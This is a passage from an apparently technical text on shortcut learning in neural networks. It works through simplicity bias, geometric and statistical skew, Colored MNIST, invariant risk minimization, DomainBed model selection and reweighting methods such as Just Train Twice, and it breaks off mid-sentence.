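Availability also depends on how complicated a rule the model needs to use a cue. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this complexity in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by counting the straight pieces in the decision boundary. Their simplest cue has high values for one class and low values for the other, so a single cut separates them. For a "7-slab" cue, the classes alternate in seven bands along a line, so separating them takes six cuts.

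Researchers tested which cues a network used by shuffling one cue's values across examples, which breaks its link with the label. In one dataset, a linear cue and 49 more complicated five-slab cues each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others at once had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complicated cues. This tendency to learn simple rules is called simplicity bias. The same kinds of network could learn the complicated cues, reaching 100% accuracy with the same number of examples once the researchers removed the linear cue.

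The networks still relied on the linear cue when it was the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues made the linear cue predict the label only 95% of the time, while several seven-slab cues predicted it 100% of the time. They tried six sizes of fully connected network and searched over learning rate, batch size and other settings. All six scored about 94% or 95% on held-out data, and about 50% when the linear cue was shuffled.

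These networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training examples, so they had fitted most of the examples that the linear cue gets wrong, without learning the slabs. Leaving counterexamples in the training data therefore doesn't ensure that a model learns the intended rule, since it may memorize them.

In an image version, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros were paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

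Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because features are easier to define in it. For example, nobody can count the cuts needed to recognize a waterbird. Total reliance on one cue may also be specific to these datasets, since the fully trained network in the Waterbirds experiment did not rely on the background alone.

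### When several cues predict the label equally well

Shah and colleagues chose cues of known complexity, whereas Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used ordinary visual properties. In their training pictures of simple shapes, the object's colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them was enough to give the right answer. The researchers then tested the networks on all combinations of these properties. For example, if small, blue and triangular objects had each belonged to a different class in training, the class a network chose for a small blue triangle showed which cue it used.

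The researchers trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another), each from ten random starting points. All three relied mainly on colour, though the convolutional network also made some use of the other properties. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size became the main cue.

The researchers repeated the experiment on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and then on age. No single cue fully explained their near-perfect accuracy on faces like those in training, and the researchers suggest that there was another, unlabelled cue. But a combination of the three could also explain it. A network that took the majority vote of the three cues would classify all such faces correctly, yet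 agree with each cue on only 75% of all possible combinations.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order in which networks used the cues by how short a description each cue needs. Earlier theory suggests that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. Their estimates of complexity matched the order. The agreement between three architectures suggests that the order depends mostly on the cues, at least in this set. Architecture matters for some other cues, such as position in the star-and-moon task.

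### Geometric and statistical skew

Simplicity can't explain every shortcut, because a model sometimes uses a partly reliable cue even when the intended feature is just as simple and predicts the label perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks of this kind in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They excluded tasks like Colored MNIST, where label noise keeps the intended feature from predicting every label, because the cue can supply the missing information. They found two mechanisms, which a small example can illustrate.

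Suppose a linear classifier has to tell camels from cows. Each animal has a shape score $s$, positive for camels and negative for cows, and a background $b$, which is $+1$ for sand and $-1$ for grass. The classifier computes $w_s s + w_b b$ and answers "camel" if the result is positive. Most camels are on sand and most cows are on grass.

A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. If every camel has a shape score of 1, every cow has $-1$, and the training set contains some conflict cases, the solution is $w_s=1$ and $w_b=0$. The classifier ignores the background, however rare the conflict cases are.

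Now add a few camels on sand that are hard to recognize, with a shape score of only 0.2, and matching cows on grass with a score of $-0.2$. The animals on unusual backgrounds all still have clear shapes. The constraints become

$$0.2\,w_s + w_b \ge 1, \qquad w_s - w_b \ge 1,$$

where the left one comes from the hard animals and the right one from the conflict cases. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_s = 5/3$ and $w_b = 2/3$. Using shape alone would require $w_s=5$, which is much larger. But the cheaper solution gives a hard-to-recognize camel on grass a score of $0.2\times 5/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$, so it calls the camel a cow. Shape alone would have classified every animal correctly.

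Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew. It arises because the larger group is harder to separate by the intended feature than the smaller group is. They found that the weights needed to classify handwritten digits and small photographs grew with the number of training images, and they suspect that this is because larger samples include more unusual examples. They also proved limits on the background weight. If $r$ is the size of the weights needed to classify the conflict cases by shape alone, divided by the size needed to classify everything by shape alone, then

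$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

In the example, $r = 1/5$, so the limits are about 0.11 and 4, and the actual weight is 0.67. The background weight has to be close to 1 when conflict cases are so few that $r$ is near zero.

Statistical skew can occur even without any hard animals. Return to the version in which every shape score is $1$ or $-1$, and suppose 95% of the animals are on their usual background. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, would eventually approach the max-margin solution and ignore the background. But its first step pushes the shape weight by an amount proportional to 1 and the background weight by $0.95-0.05=0.9$. The conflict cases later act against the background weight, but by then the loss is small and the updates are weak. If training starts with zero weights, uses an exponential loss and takes very small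 steps, the ratio of the weights after training time $t$ is

$$\frac{w_b}{w_s} = \frac{\ln(1+1.9t)-\ln(1+0.1t)}{\ln(1+1.9t)+\ln(1+0.1t)}.$$

The ratio is 0.62 at $t=10$, 0.24 at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.11 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. Training a thousand times longer, from $t=1{,}000$ to $t=1{,}000{,}000$, only about halves it. If a camel with a shape score of 0.2 appeared on grass at test time, the classifier would get it wrong after training to $t=1{,}000$ and right after training to $t=1{,}000{,}000$.

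To isolate statistical skew in real networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, adding a cue that agreed with the label to one and a cue that contradicted it to the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it was ten times the size of the other. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still did worse when the cue shifted.

Duplicating the existing conflict cases can remove the statistical skew, but it would not change a max-margin classifier. Removing the geometric skew requires new conflict cases as hard as the hardest ordinary ones. In the example, adding one hard camel on grass and one matching cow on sand would bring the background weight back to zero.

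### Training time, model size and the share of conflict cases

In that linear example, more training helps, but slowly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a nonlinear network whose intended rule is harder than the cue. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, so neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the cue, which matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

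They trained a network with one hidden layer using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one batch of examples at a time. They proved that, when $d$ is large, the network gets nearly all the ordinary examples right and nearly all the conflict cases wrong. This happens after roughly as much training as would be enough to learn XOR without the cue.

The weights for the cue grow exponentially almost from the start. The weights for XOR grow too, but from a much smaller base. Once the network confidently classifies most examples using the cue, those examples produce very little gradient, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

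The proof requires the share of conflict cases to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, along with small initial weights, a suitable width and learning rate, and very large batches. It doesn't rule out the network eventually learning XOR. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share constant in simulations with $d=100$, the network eventually learned XOR if the share was large enough. It also kept the cue, with different neurons handling the two features.

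In their simplified calculation for one neuron, XOR takes about 4.7 times as long to overtake the cue when the share of conflict cases is cut from 10% to 1%, and about 32 times as long when it is cut to 0.1%. These figures assume the XOR weight starts at 0.01.

Chou and Hoang (2026) found in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that more conflict cases can also hurt. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 is odd or even. The planted cue was whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied how often the cue agreed with the answer, trained for 15,000 passes through the data and tested on 2,048 conflict cases. The table shows how many of 30 runs got every conflict case right at some check during training. An attention head is a component that selects which parts of the input to combine.

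| Model | Cue agrees 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

When the cue agreed with the correct answer 70% or 90% of the time, nearly all one-layer models relied on the shortcut throughout training. They got almost all ordinary examples right and most conflict cases wrong. The two-layer models abandoned the shortcut more often when the cue was more reliable. In the 50% column, the cue carries no information, so failures there are due to models not learning the sum rule well enough rather than to shortcut learning.

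Chou and Hoang suggest that the cue helps by letting the model quickly get the easy majority right. Those examples then produce little gradient, so the conflict cases dominate training. At 90% agreement, conflict cases produced about 17 times as much gradient as ordinary ones in the models with two layers and two heads. In the XOR proof, a similar loss of gradient from the majority prevents the model from learning the intended rule, but there the share of conflict cases is vanishingly small. In the parity task it is 10%, and the model sees the same 16,384 examples thousands of times. The explanation rests on correlations because Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients to test it.

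The advantage of the second layer also depends on the task. When the task was to give the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the cue was the same remainder for the largest number, one type of one-layer model succeeded in 15 of 30 runs, while the best two-layer model succeeded in 8. Models can also escape the shortcut only temporarily. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 runs with two layers and two heads succeeded on the original task at 90% agreement, but 15 of these later returned to nearly the shortcut's performance. The rule a researcher reported for those runs would therefore depend on when they stopped training.

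Batch size can also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report that smaller batches reduced reliance on colour in Colored MNIST, while adding random noise to the images increased it. They argue that training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, while training on small batches favours core features. This may be compatible with the XOR proof, in which SGD learns the shortcut, because the two results rest on different assumptions. The XOR proof assumes batches so large that their gradients are close to the average over all data, while Li and colleagues assume that the network already has separate parts for the two features.

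### A cue that the model did not use

A cue can match the label perfectly and still have no measurable effect. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, built five traps from real recordings. In each, every training clip of one target sound also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and none of the clips of the other four classes did. They trained a small classifier on top of an existing audio model whose weights they kept fixed, and tested it on target clips with and without the second sound.

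Each score below is the average of two recalls (the share correctly identified), one for the target class and one for everything else. The last column gives the same difference for a classifier whose training clips never contained the second sound.

| Target and planted cue | With the cue | Without the cue | Difference, in points | Difference when trained without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | 7.5 | −9.8 |
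| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | 13.0 | 0.6 |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | −0.6 | −3.5 |

Bolaños and colleagues counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly better with the cue than without it. Four of the five pairs met this criterion, all but dog and clock ($p = 0.433$). The last column shows a weakness in the criterion, because the clips with and without the cue are different recordings and may differ in difficulty. Bird clips with wind were easier even for a classifier never trained on wind, so the wind shortcut probably accounts for only part of the 17.6 points. By the same comparison, the clock had at most a small effect for dogs. Each class had only about 50 test clips, so a weak shortcut could have gone unnoticed.

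The researchers don't explain why the clock had so little effect. Ticking may be quiet or hard to extract from the fixed audio model's output, or barking may be so easy to recognize that another cue added little. Either way, the designers could not predict what the classifier would learn just by knowing that the correlation in the training data was perfect.

A trap result therefore depends on both the learner and the setting. If a model trained with a new method scores well on the dog and clock clips, the method may not be the reason, because ordinary training avoided that shortcut too. To show that a method prevents a shortcut, researchers first have to show that the same model learns the shortcut when trained in the ordinary way on the same data for a comparable time.

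## Colored MNIST worked through: how a trap scores a method

Colored MNIST is simple enough that we can work out on paper what each decision rule will score on it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built it to test a mitigation method of the same name. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, and turned each digit into an example in three steps:

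1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Colour the digit to match the final label (red for 1, green for 0), but use the wrong colour in a fixed share of cases.

Colored MNIST has two training sets and a test set, called environments. The colour disagrees with the label in 20% of the first training set, 10% of the second and 90% of the test set. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which uses the same task, lists 30,000 examples for each training set and 10,000 for the test set.

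The intended rule is to answer by shape. Because of the flipped labels, even a perfect reader of digits scores only 75%, in training and at test. A model that answers by colour scores 80% on one training set and 90% on the other, so 85% on the two together, and 10% at test. The colour depends only on the final label, so we can multiply the probabilities to get every combination:

| Shape rule | Colour rule | Share of pooled training data | Share of test data |
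|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |

The two rules disagree on 32.5% of the training examples, as in the shape-and-colour example from Lin and colleagues, which has the same percentages. Colour is right in about 65% of these disagreements (21.25/32.5), so a model that has learned both cues perfectly should go with colour every time they disagree. Shape can still help the model judge how confident to be, since the answer is right 94% of the time when the cues agree, but the most accurate rule for choosing an answer on the training data ignores shape.

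Colored MNIST is an unusual trap because the intended rule is 10 points less accurate on the training data than the shortcut, colour. Ordinary training would therefore choose colour even if it had no bias towards simple cues. In Waterbirds and the star-and-moon pictures, the intended rule was at least as accurate on the training data as the shortcut. It may have been less accurate for the skin-lesion network that relied on doctors' ink marks.

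The trap depends on the label noise. Suppose the designers had flipped only 5% of the labels and changed nothing else. Shape would then score 95% and colour would still score 85%. The rules would disagree on 18.5% of the training examples, and shape would be right in 77% of those, so the most accurate training rule would be the intended one. In general, if the designers flip a share $\eta$ of the labels and the colour is wrong in a share $p$ of the pooled training data, colour wins the disagreements only when

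$$\eta(1-p) > (1-\eta)\,p, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \eta > p.$$

When $p$ is 15%, the trap needs more than 15% label noise. With less noise, a network might still use colour because colour is easier to extract than shape, but the designers would have to check that it did.

### What the test score measures

On this test, a higher score does not mean that a model has learned more about shape. The last column below is for a test that Arjovsky and colleagues did not use, in which the colour is random.

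| Rule | Pooled training data | Original test | Test with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 85% | 10% | 50% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite of colour | 15% | 90% | 50% |

A method that erases everything the model has learned scores 50% by guessing, 40 points above the colour rule. A model that inverts the colour rule, answering "0" for red and "1" for green, scores 90%, which is 15 points above the intended rule and the highest score any rule can expect on this test. The inverted answer matches the shape rule's whenever shape and colour disagree, and it is usually right when they agree, because at test both are then wrong three times out of four.

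No sensible training method would learn to invert the colour from these training sets, where that rule scores 15%. But a researcher who adjusts a method while looking at test scores can raise them by pushing the method toward that rule, and a middling test score alone can't rule this out. For example, a model that inverted the colour on 42% of the images and guessed on the rest would score 67% without having learned any shapes. Reporting the training score as well would help, because this model would score only 35% on the training data. Testing with random colours would also solve the problem, since a model can then beat 50% only by using shape.

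### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the two training sets separate, so it can use the fact that only shape is equally reliable in both. Just giving more weight to the harder set would not help, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both sets.

IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average loss on training set $e$, the objective is

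$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The method looks for features for which the same classifier is best on every training set, and among those it chooses the ones that predict well. A representation that includes colour fails the first condition because the best classifier would give colour more weight in the second set than in the first.

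Checking the condition exactly would mean solving an optimization problem inside another one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1. The network outputs one number, whose sign is the answer and whose size is the confidence, and the classifier just multiplies that number by $w=1$. The new objective is

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

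The gradient is zero when making the model uniformly more or less confident would not reduce the loss on that training set. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so we can calculate the penalty by hand. Write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$ and use half the squared error as the loss. The best output for a cue is then the share of cases it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. For colour, that is 0.6 in the first training set and 0.8 in the second, so a model that compromises on 0.7 is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, and it incurs a penalty. For shape, the best output is 0.5 in both sets, so the penalty is zero. A model that always outputs 0 also has zero penalty, but its loss is 0.5 in each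 training set, compared with 0.375 for shape.

Which rule scores better under IRMv1 depends on $\lambda$. In the two-bit version, the rule that ordinary training finds has a total loss of about 0.44 on the two training sets, while the shape rule has 0.75. The penalty on the ordinary rule is only about 0.0036, so if $\lambda$ is below about 87, the ordinary rule still has a lower IRMv1 objective than the shape rule. This threshold would differ for a real network with another loss.

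Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks ten times with each method and got these average accuracies:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training must have memorized some of the noisy labels, because its 87.4% is higher than the 85% we could expect from any general rule. IRM's two scores are good evidence that its network learned shape. They are close together, and the training score is too high for the network to have been guessing or inverting the colour. Both scores are about what we would get if 5% of the answers followed colour and the rest followed a shape rule that was right 70% of the time.

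The result is weaker evidence that IRM's particular idea of invariance was responsible. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that some older methods, which make the features of each class look alike across training sets, could in principle solve this task equally well. These methods would fail if the mix of digits differed between the training sets, but in Colored MNIST it doesn't.

IRMv1 can also fail to learn anything. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), networks trained with the usual form of the penalty on two versions of Colored MNIST ended with a training and test loss of 0.69, the same as a model that gives each answer a probability of one half. On one version, ordinary training had a test loss of 1.44, so IRMv1 looked better despite having learned nothing. Enforcing the same condition differently reduced the training loss on that version to 0.62, but the test loss stayed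 at 0.69.

### Objections from theory, and what survives them

IRM's success on Colored MNIST doesn't carry over to some tasks that look very similar. Kamath and colleagues kept the two-bit task but lowered the label noise to 10% and made the colour wrong in 20% and 25% of the two training sets. These are the losses when the colour is wrong in 90% of the test data:

| Predictor | Test loss |
|---|---|
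| IRM's exact objective | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| IRM with the simplified classifier behind IRMv1 | 0.38 |
| Always output 0 | 0.50 |

The simplified condition still allows a predictor that uses colour. Suppose the model outputs $a$ times the shape bit plus $b$ times the colour bit. With 10% label noise, $a=0.625$ and $b=0.331$ make the gradient exactly zero for any correlation between colour and label, so adding more training sets would not rule this predictor out. It also has a lower training loss than the shape rule, so the method selects it.

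The same algebra explains why the original task went well. If $m$ is the share of labels that match the shape minus the share that don't, a mixture of this kind needs

$$a=\frac{1}{2m}, \qquad b^2=\frac12-\frac{1}{4m^2}.$$

The second equation has a solution with some weight on colour only if $m$ is above 0.707, which requires label noise below about 14.6%. Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so this problem can't occur there.

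However, all the predictors in that comparison except the constant one give the same answers. Shape is the stronger cue when the noise is only 10%, so they all follow it and would score 90% at test. The simplified method does worse only in how confident it is, so a researcher who reported accuracy alone would see no failure.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that the number of unreliable cues also matters. In their model, each example has some features whose relation to the label is fixed and $d_e$ features whose relation to it varies between training sets. If everything is linear, IRM finds exactly the intended predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training sets. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on the varying features, and there is a predictor that uses only those features and has a lower training loss than the intended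 one.

Colored MNIST has two training sets and one planted cue, so by the theorem's count the task is as easy as possible. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes normally distributed features and a linear task. The background of a photograph, by contrast, might vary in hundreds of ways, and few researchers have hundreds of training sets. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that their guarantee requires the number of training sets to grow with the size of the problem, but they called this requirement pessimistic because two were often enough in their experiments.

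For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that follows the intended rule on almost all inputs that resemble the training data and the ordinary rule on inputs far from them. This predictor incurs almost no penalty, because the penalty depends only on the training data. If the unreliable features reverse at test and are far from their training values, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The test digits in Colored MNIST are red and green like the training digits, but in different proportions, so such a predictor would have no unfamiliar inputs on which to switch rules. Kamath and colleagues cite related work by Ahuja and colleagues, who argue that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially.

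There is still a reasonable case for IRM. In the two-bit example, the exact objective finds the right predictor, so the fault is in the approximation. Arjovsky and colleagues had themselves asked whether a linear classifier might allow non-invariant predictors. Rosenfeld's linear theorem also guarantees success when the training sets outnumber the unreliable features. The nonlinear result shows that a bad solution exists, but training may not find it. However, none of this shows that IRM removes shortcuts from real data, as people might conclude from the 66.9%. For that, its users would need many training sets, or a reason to think that only a few cues are unreliable.

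Results on coloured digits also depend on the details of the task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version with two colours per label, on which IRM, run with its designers' own code, did no better than ordinary training, while removing the colour worked perfectly. We should expect this if the two labels shared no colours, because colour would then predict the label perfectly in every training set and IRM would have no basis for discarding it.

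### How model selection decides the result

IRM's test score depends on how the researcher chooses $\lambda$, the learning rate and the other settings. Suppose a researcher trains 20 IRM networks with different settings, and some follow colour, some follow shape and some guess. On held-out examples from the training sets, these score about 85%, 75% and 50% respectively. If the researcher keeps the network with the best held-out score, it will follow colour and score 10% at test. If the researcher instead chooses among the same 20 using data like the test data, the chosen network will follow shape and score about 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues say which data they used to choose $\lambda$ in an earlier experiment with artificial data, but they don't say how they chose it for Colored MNIST.

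Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both also worked on IRM, measured how much this matters (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings, and they built DomainBed, a testbed that compares methods under three rules for choosing settings. "Domain" here means an environment.

- **Training-domain validation.** Hold out 20% of each training domain, pool these examples, and choose the model with the best accuracy on them.
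- **Leave-one-domain-out.** For each setting, train once per training domain with that domain left out, and test on the one left out. Choose the setting with the best average and retrain on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation, or "oracle" selection.** Choose the model with the best accuracy on 20% of the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark a method, since it uses test data. They allowed 20 looks per method, one for each setting, and no early stopping.

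*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method and repeated the whole study three times. For IRM, it drew the penalty weight $\lambda$ from a range between 0.1 and 100,000. It also used each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn as the test, so the usual reversed-colour test makes up only one third of its average.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training, colour reversed | IRM, colour reversed | Ordinary training, average of three tests | IRM, average of three tests |
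|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 10.0% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 30.0% | 65.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

With training-domain validation, IRM did no better than ordinary training and scored the same as a pure colour rule would. With test-domain validation, it scored 65.2%, close to the 66.9% originally reported. So IRM can find networks that classify mostly by shape, but its users can't identify them using held-out training data.

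Choosing models on test data also raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 10% to 30%. A fair comparison therefore gives IRM an advantage of 35 points (65.2% versus 30.0%), not 55 (65.2% versus 10.0%). The larger figure comes from letting only IRM benefit from the test data, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against.

Leaving one training domain out doesn't imitate the shift to the reversed-colour test, because colour mostly matches the label in both training domains. A colour rule trained on one therefore scores 80% or 90% on the other.

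The other two tests are hardly traps. When the test domain is the one with 10% wrong colours, the training domains have 20% and 90%, so colour matches the label in only 45% of the pooled data and is a much worse cue than shape. Ordinary training with training-domain validation scored 72.7% on this test and 73.2% on the domain with 20% wrong colours. Averaging these with the 10.0% on the trap gives 52.0%. That average combines scores close to the best possible on two easy tasks with complete failure on the trap, but it can be mistaken for mediocre performance on a single task.

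On these two tests, choosing settings by leaving a domain out lowered the accuracy of ordinary training to about 46%. Each trial run had only one training domain, and colour in the domain left out mostly went with the opposite label. A colour rule scores far below 50% on that domain, while guessing scores 50%, so the procedure may have favoured settings that learned little.

Another method, MMD, which makes the distribution of a network's features similar across domains, scored 50.2% on the reversed-colour test with test-domain validation. That is 20 points better than ordinary training, but only about what guessing would score. Without MMD's training accuracy or a test with random colours, we can't tell whether it learned anything about shape.

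### The comparison across seven datasets

DomainBed also includes six datasets without a planted colour cue. Rotated MNIST contains digits turned by different angles. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet contain pictures of objects in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight other methods, including IRM and a version of the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds.

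| Selection rule | Ordinary training | IRM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

These are averages over the seven datasets. CORAL, like MMD, matches features across domains. No method beat ordinary training by as much as one point under any selection rule.

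Some of the small leads come entirely from Colored MNIST. With test-domain validation, IRM is 0.3 points ahead of ordinary training when averaged over all seven datasets. Without Colored MNIST, IRM averages about 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%. MMD also falls behind ordinary training, at 70.4%, so its first place depends on a dataset where its best result looks like guessing. A lead in an average over many benchmarks can therefore come from a single trap, and doesn't show that the method helps anywhere else.

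Ordinary training did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger image network than most earlier studies, varied the training images by cropping and recolouring them, and tuned the settings. This gave 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best previously published method. Other methods might also improve with the same treatment, so they don't claim to have refuted the earlier work. But some of the advantage earlier papers reported may have come from a weak baseline.

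The seven datasets don't all test the same ability. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, a change of domain in Colored MNIST changes how the image relates to the label, while in the other six it mostly changes how the images look. A method could be good at ignoring planted cues and still not help a network trained on photographs to recognize sketches. So we can't confidently conclude from IRM's poor average that it fails against shortcuts, or from its success on coloured digits that it works on photographs.

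### Whether later work changes the picture

Later researchers have also addressed model selection. *SAND-mask* (2021) tests another mitigation method on DomainBed and reports separate results for training-domain and test-domain validation. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that averages over domains can hide very poor performance on the worst one, as the 52.0% does. They propose selecting models with a statistical measure of whether the features that should be stable are independent of the others given the label, and report that this works better than the standard validation rules.

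A new selection rule of this kind could change the result on Colored MNIST, but a better training method might not be enough. If researchers choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out training data, they will choose a model that follows colour, which scores 85%, over one that follows shape, which scores 75%. Under that rule, a method could pass the reversed-colour test only if none of its candidate models followed colour.

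The seven-dataset ranking is less secure. It dates from 2020 and covers nine methods, so it doesn't show whether the newest methods beat an equally well-tuned baseline.

Researchers still use Colored MNIST to support new methods. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) uses it as a controlled check on a method that needs neither shortcut labels nor conflict cases. During training, the method adds the most noise to the internal features that correlate most strongly with the label. The hypothesis is that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than the intended features do. This is true by construction in the original Colored MNIST. With 5% label noise it would be false, and the method would add more noise to shape than to colour.

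## Methods whose assumptions match the trap

Like the method of Pal and colleagues, other mitigation methods assume something about how shortcuts differ from intended rules, and researchers often test them on traps whose design satisfies those assumptions. A good score then shows that the method works when its assumption is true. To learn how much the score depends on the assumption, we can change the trap so that the assumption is false.

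### The network learns the shortcut first

Just Train Twice assumes that a network learns the shortcut before the intended rule. It has three steps:

1. Give a network ordinary training for a few epochs (passes through the data).
2. List the training examples that it still gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from scratch, counting each listed example several times.

If the first network follows the shortcut, the list will consist mostly of conflict cases, and counting them several times makes the shortcut less useful to the second network. Waterbirds fits this assumption well. After one epoch, Sagawa and colleagues' network mostly followed the background, so a list made then would probably contain most of the waterbirds on land. After full training, the list would be empty because the network had fitted every training image.

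Label noise can break the method. In Colored MNIST, a first network that follows colour exactly is wrong on 15% of the pooled training data. If the second network counts each of these examples $k$ times, colour is right on a share

$$\frac{85}{85+15k}$$

of the reweighted data, while shape is still right on 75% of it. Shape is the better cue when $k$ is between about 1.9 and 17. Above 17, the opposite of colour is right more than 75% of the time, so the most accurate rule on the reweighted data is to invert the colour. That rule ignores shape but does best on the usual reversed-colour test, so a researcher who chose $k$ on data like the test data would prefer it.

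A second shortcut also causes trouble. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a trap called UrbanCars, where the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a car in the middle and two planted cues, the background and an object on the right. Urban cars usually appear against backgrounds like alleys, next to objects like fire hydrants, and country cars against backgrounds like forest roads, next to objects like cows. Each cue agrees with the label in 95% of the training pictures, independently of the other, so both cues are wrong in only 0.25%.

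After one epoch of ordinary training, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of a balanced set of pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The list of mistakes therefore depends on when the first network's training stops. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the final network lost when one or both cues pointed to the wrong answer, compared with data like the training data.

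| Training | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first network stopped after 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network stopped after 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

Stopping after one epoch reduced reliance on the background but slightly increased reliance on the object. Stopping after two epochs did the reverse. Both versions still did much better than ordinary training when both cues were wrong. A tester who knew only about the background would have called the first version a success and the second a failure.

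### A small network can learn only the shortcut

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, use a weak network to find the shortcut instead of a briefly trained one. They argue that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so we should be suspicious of anything a very small network can learn. Their method first trains a small network and then gives each training example $i$ the weight

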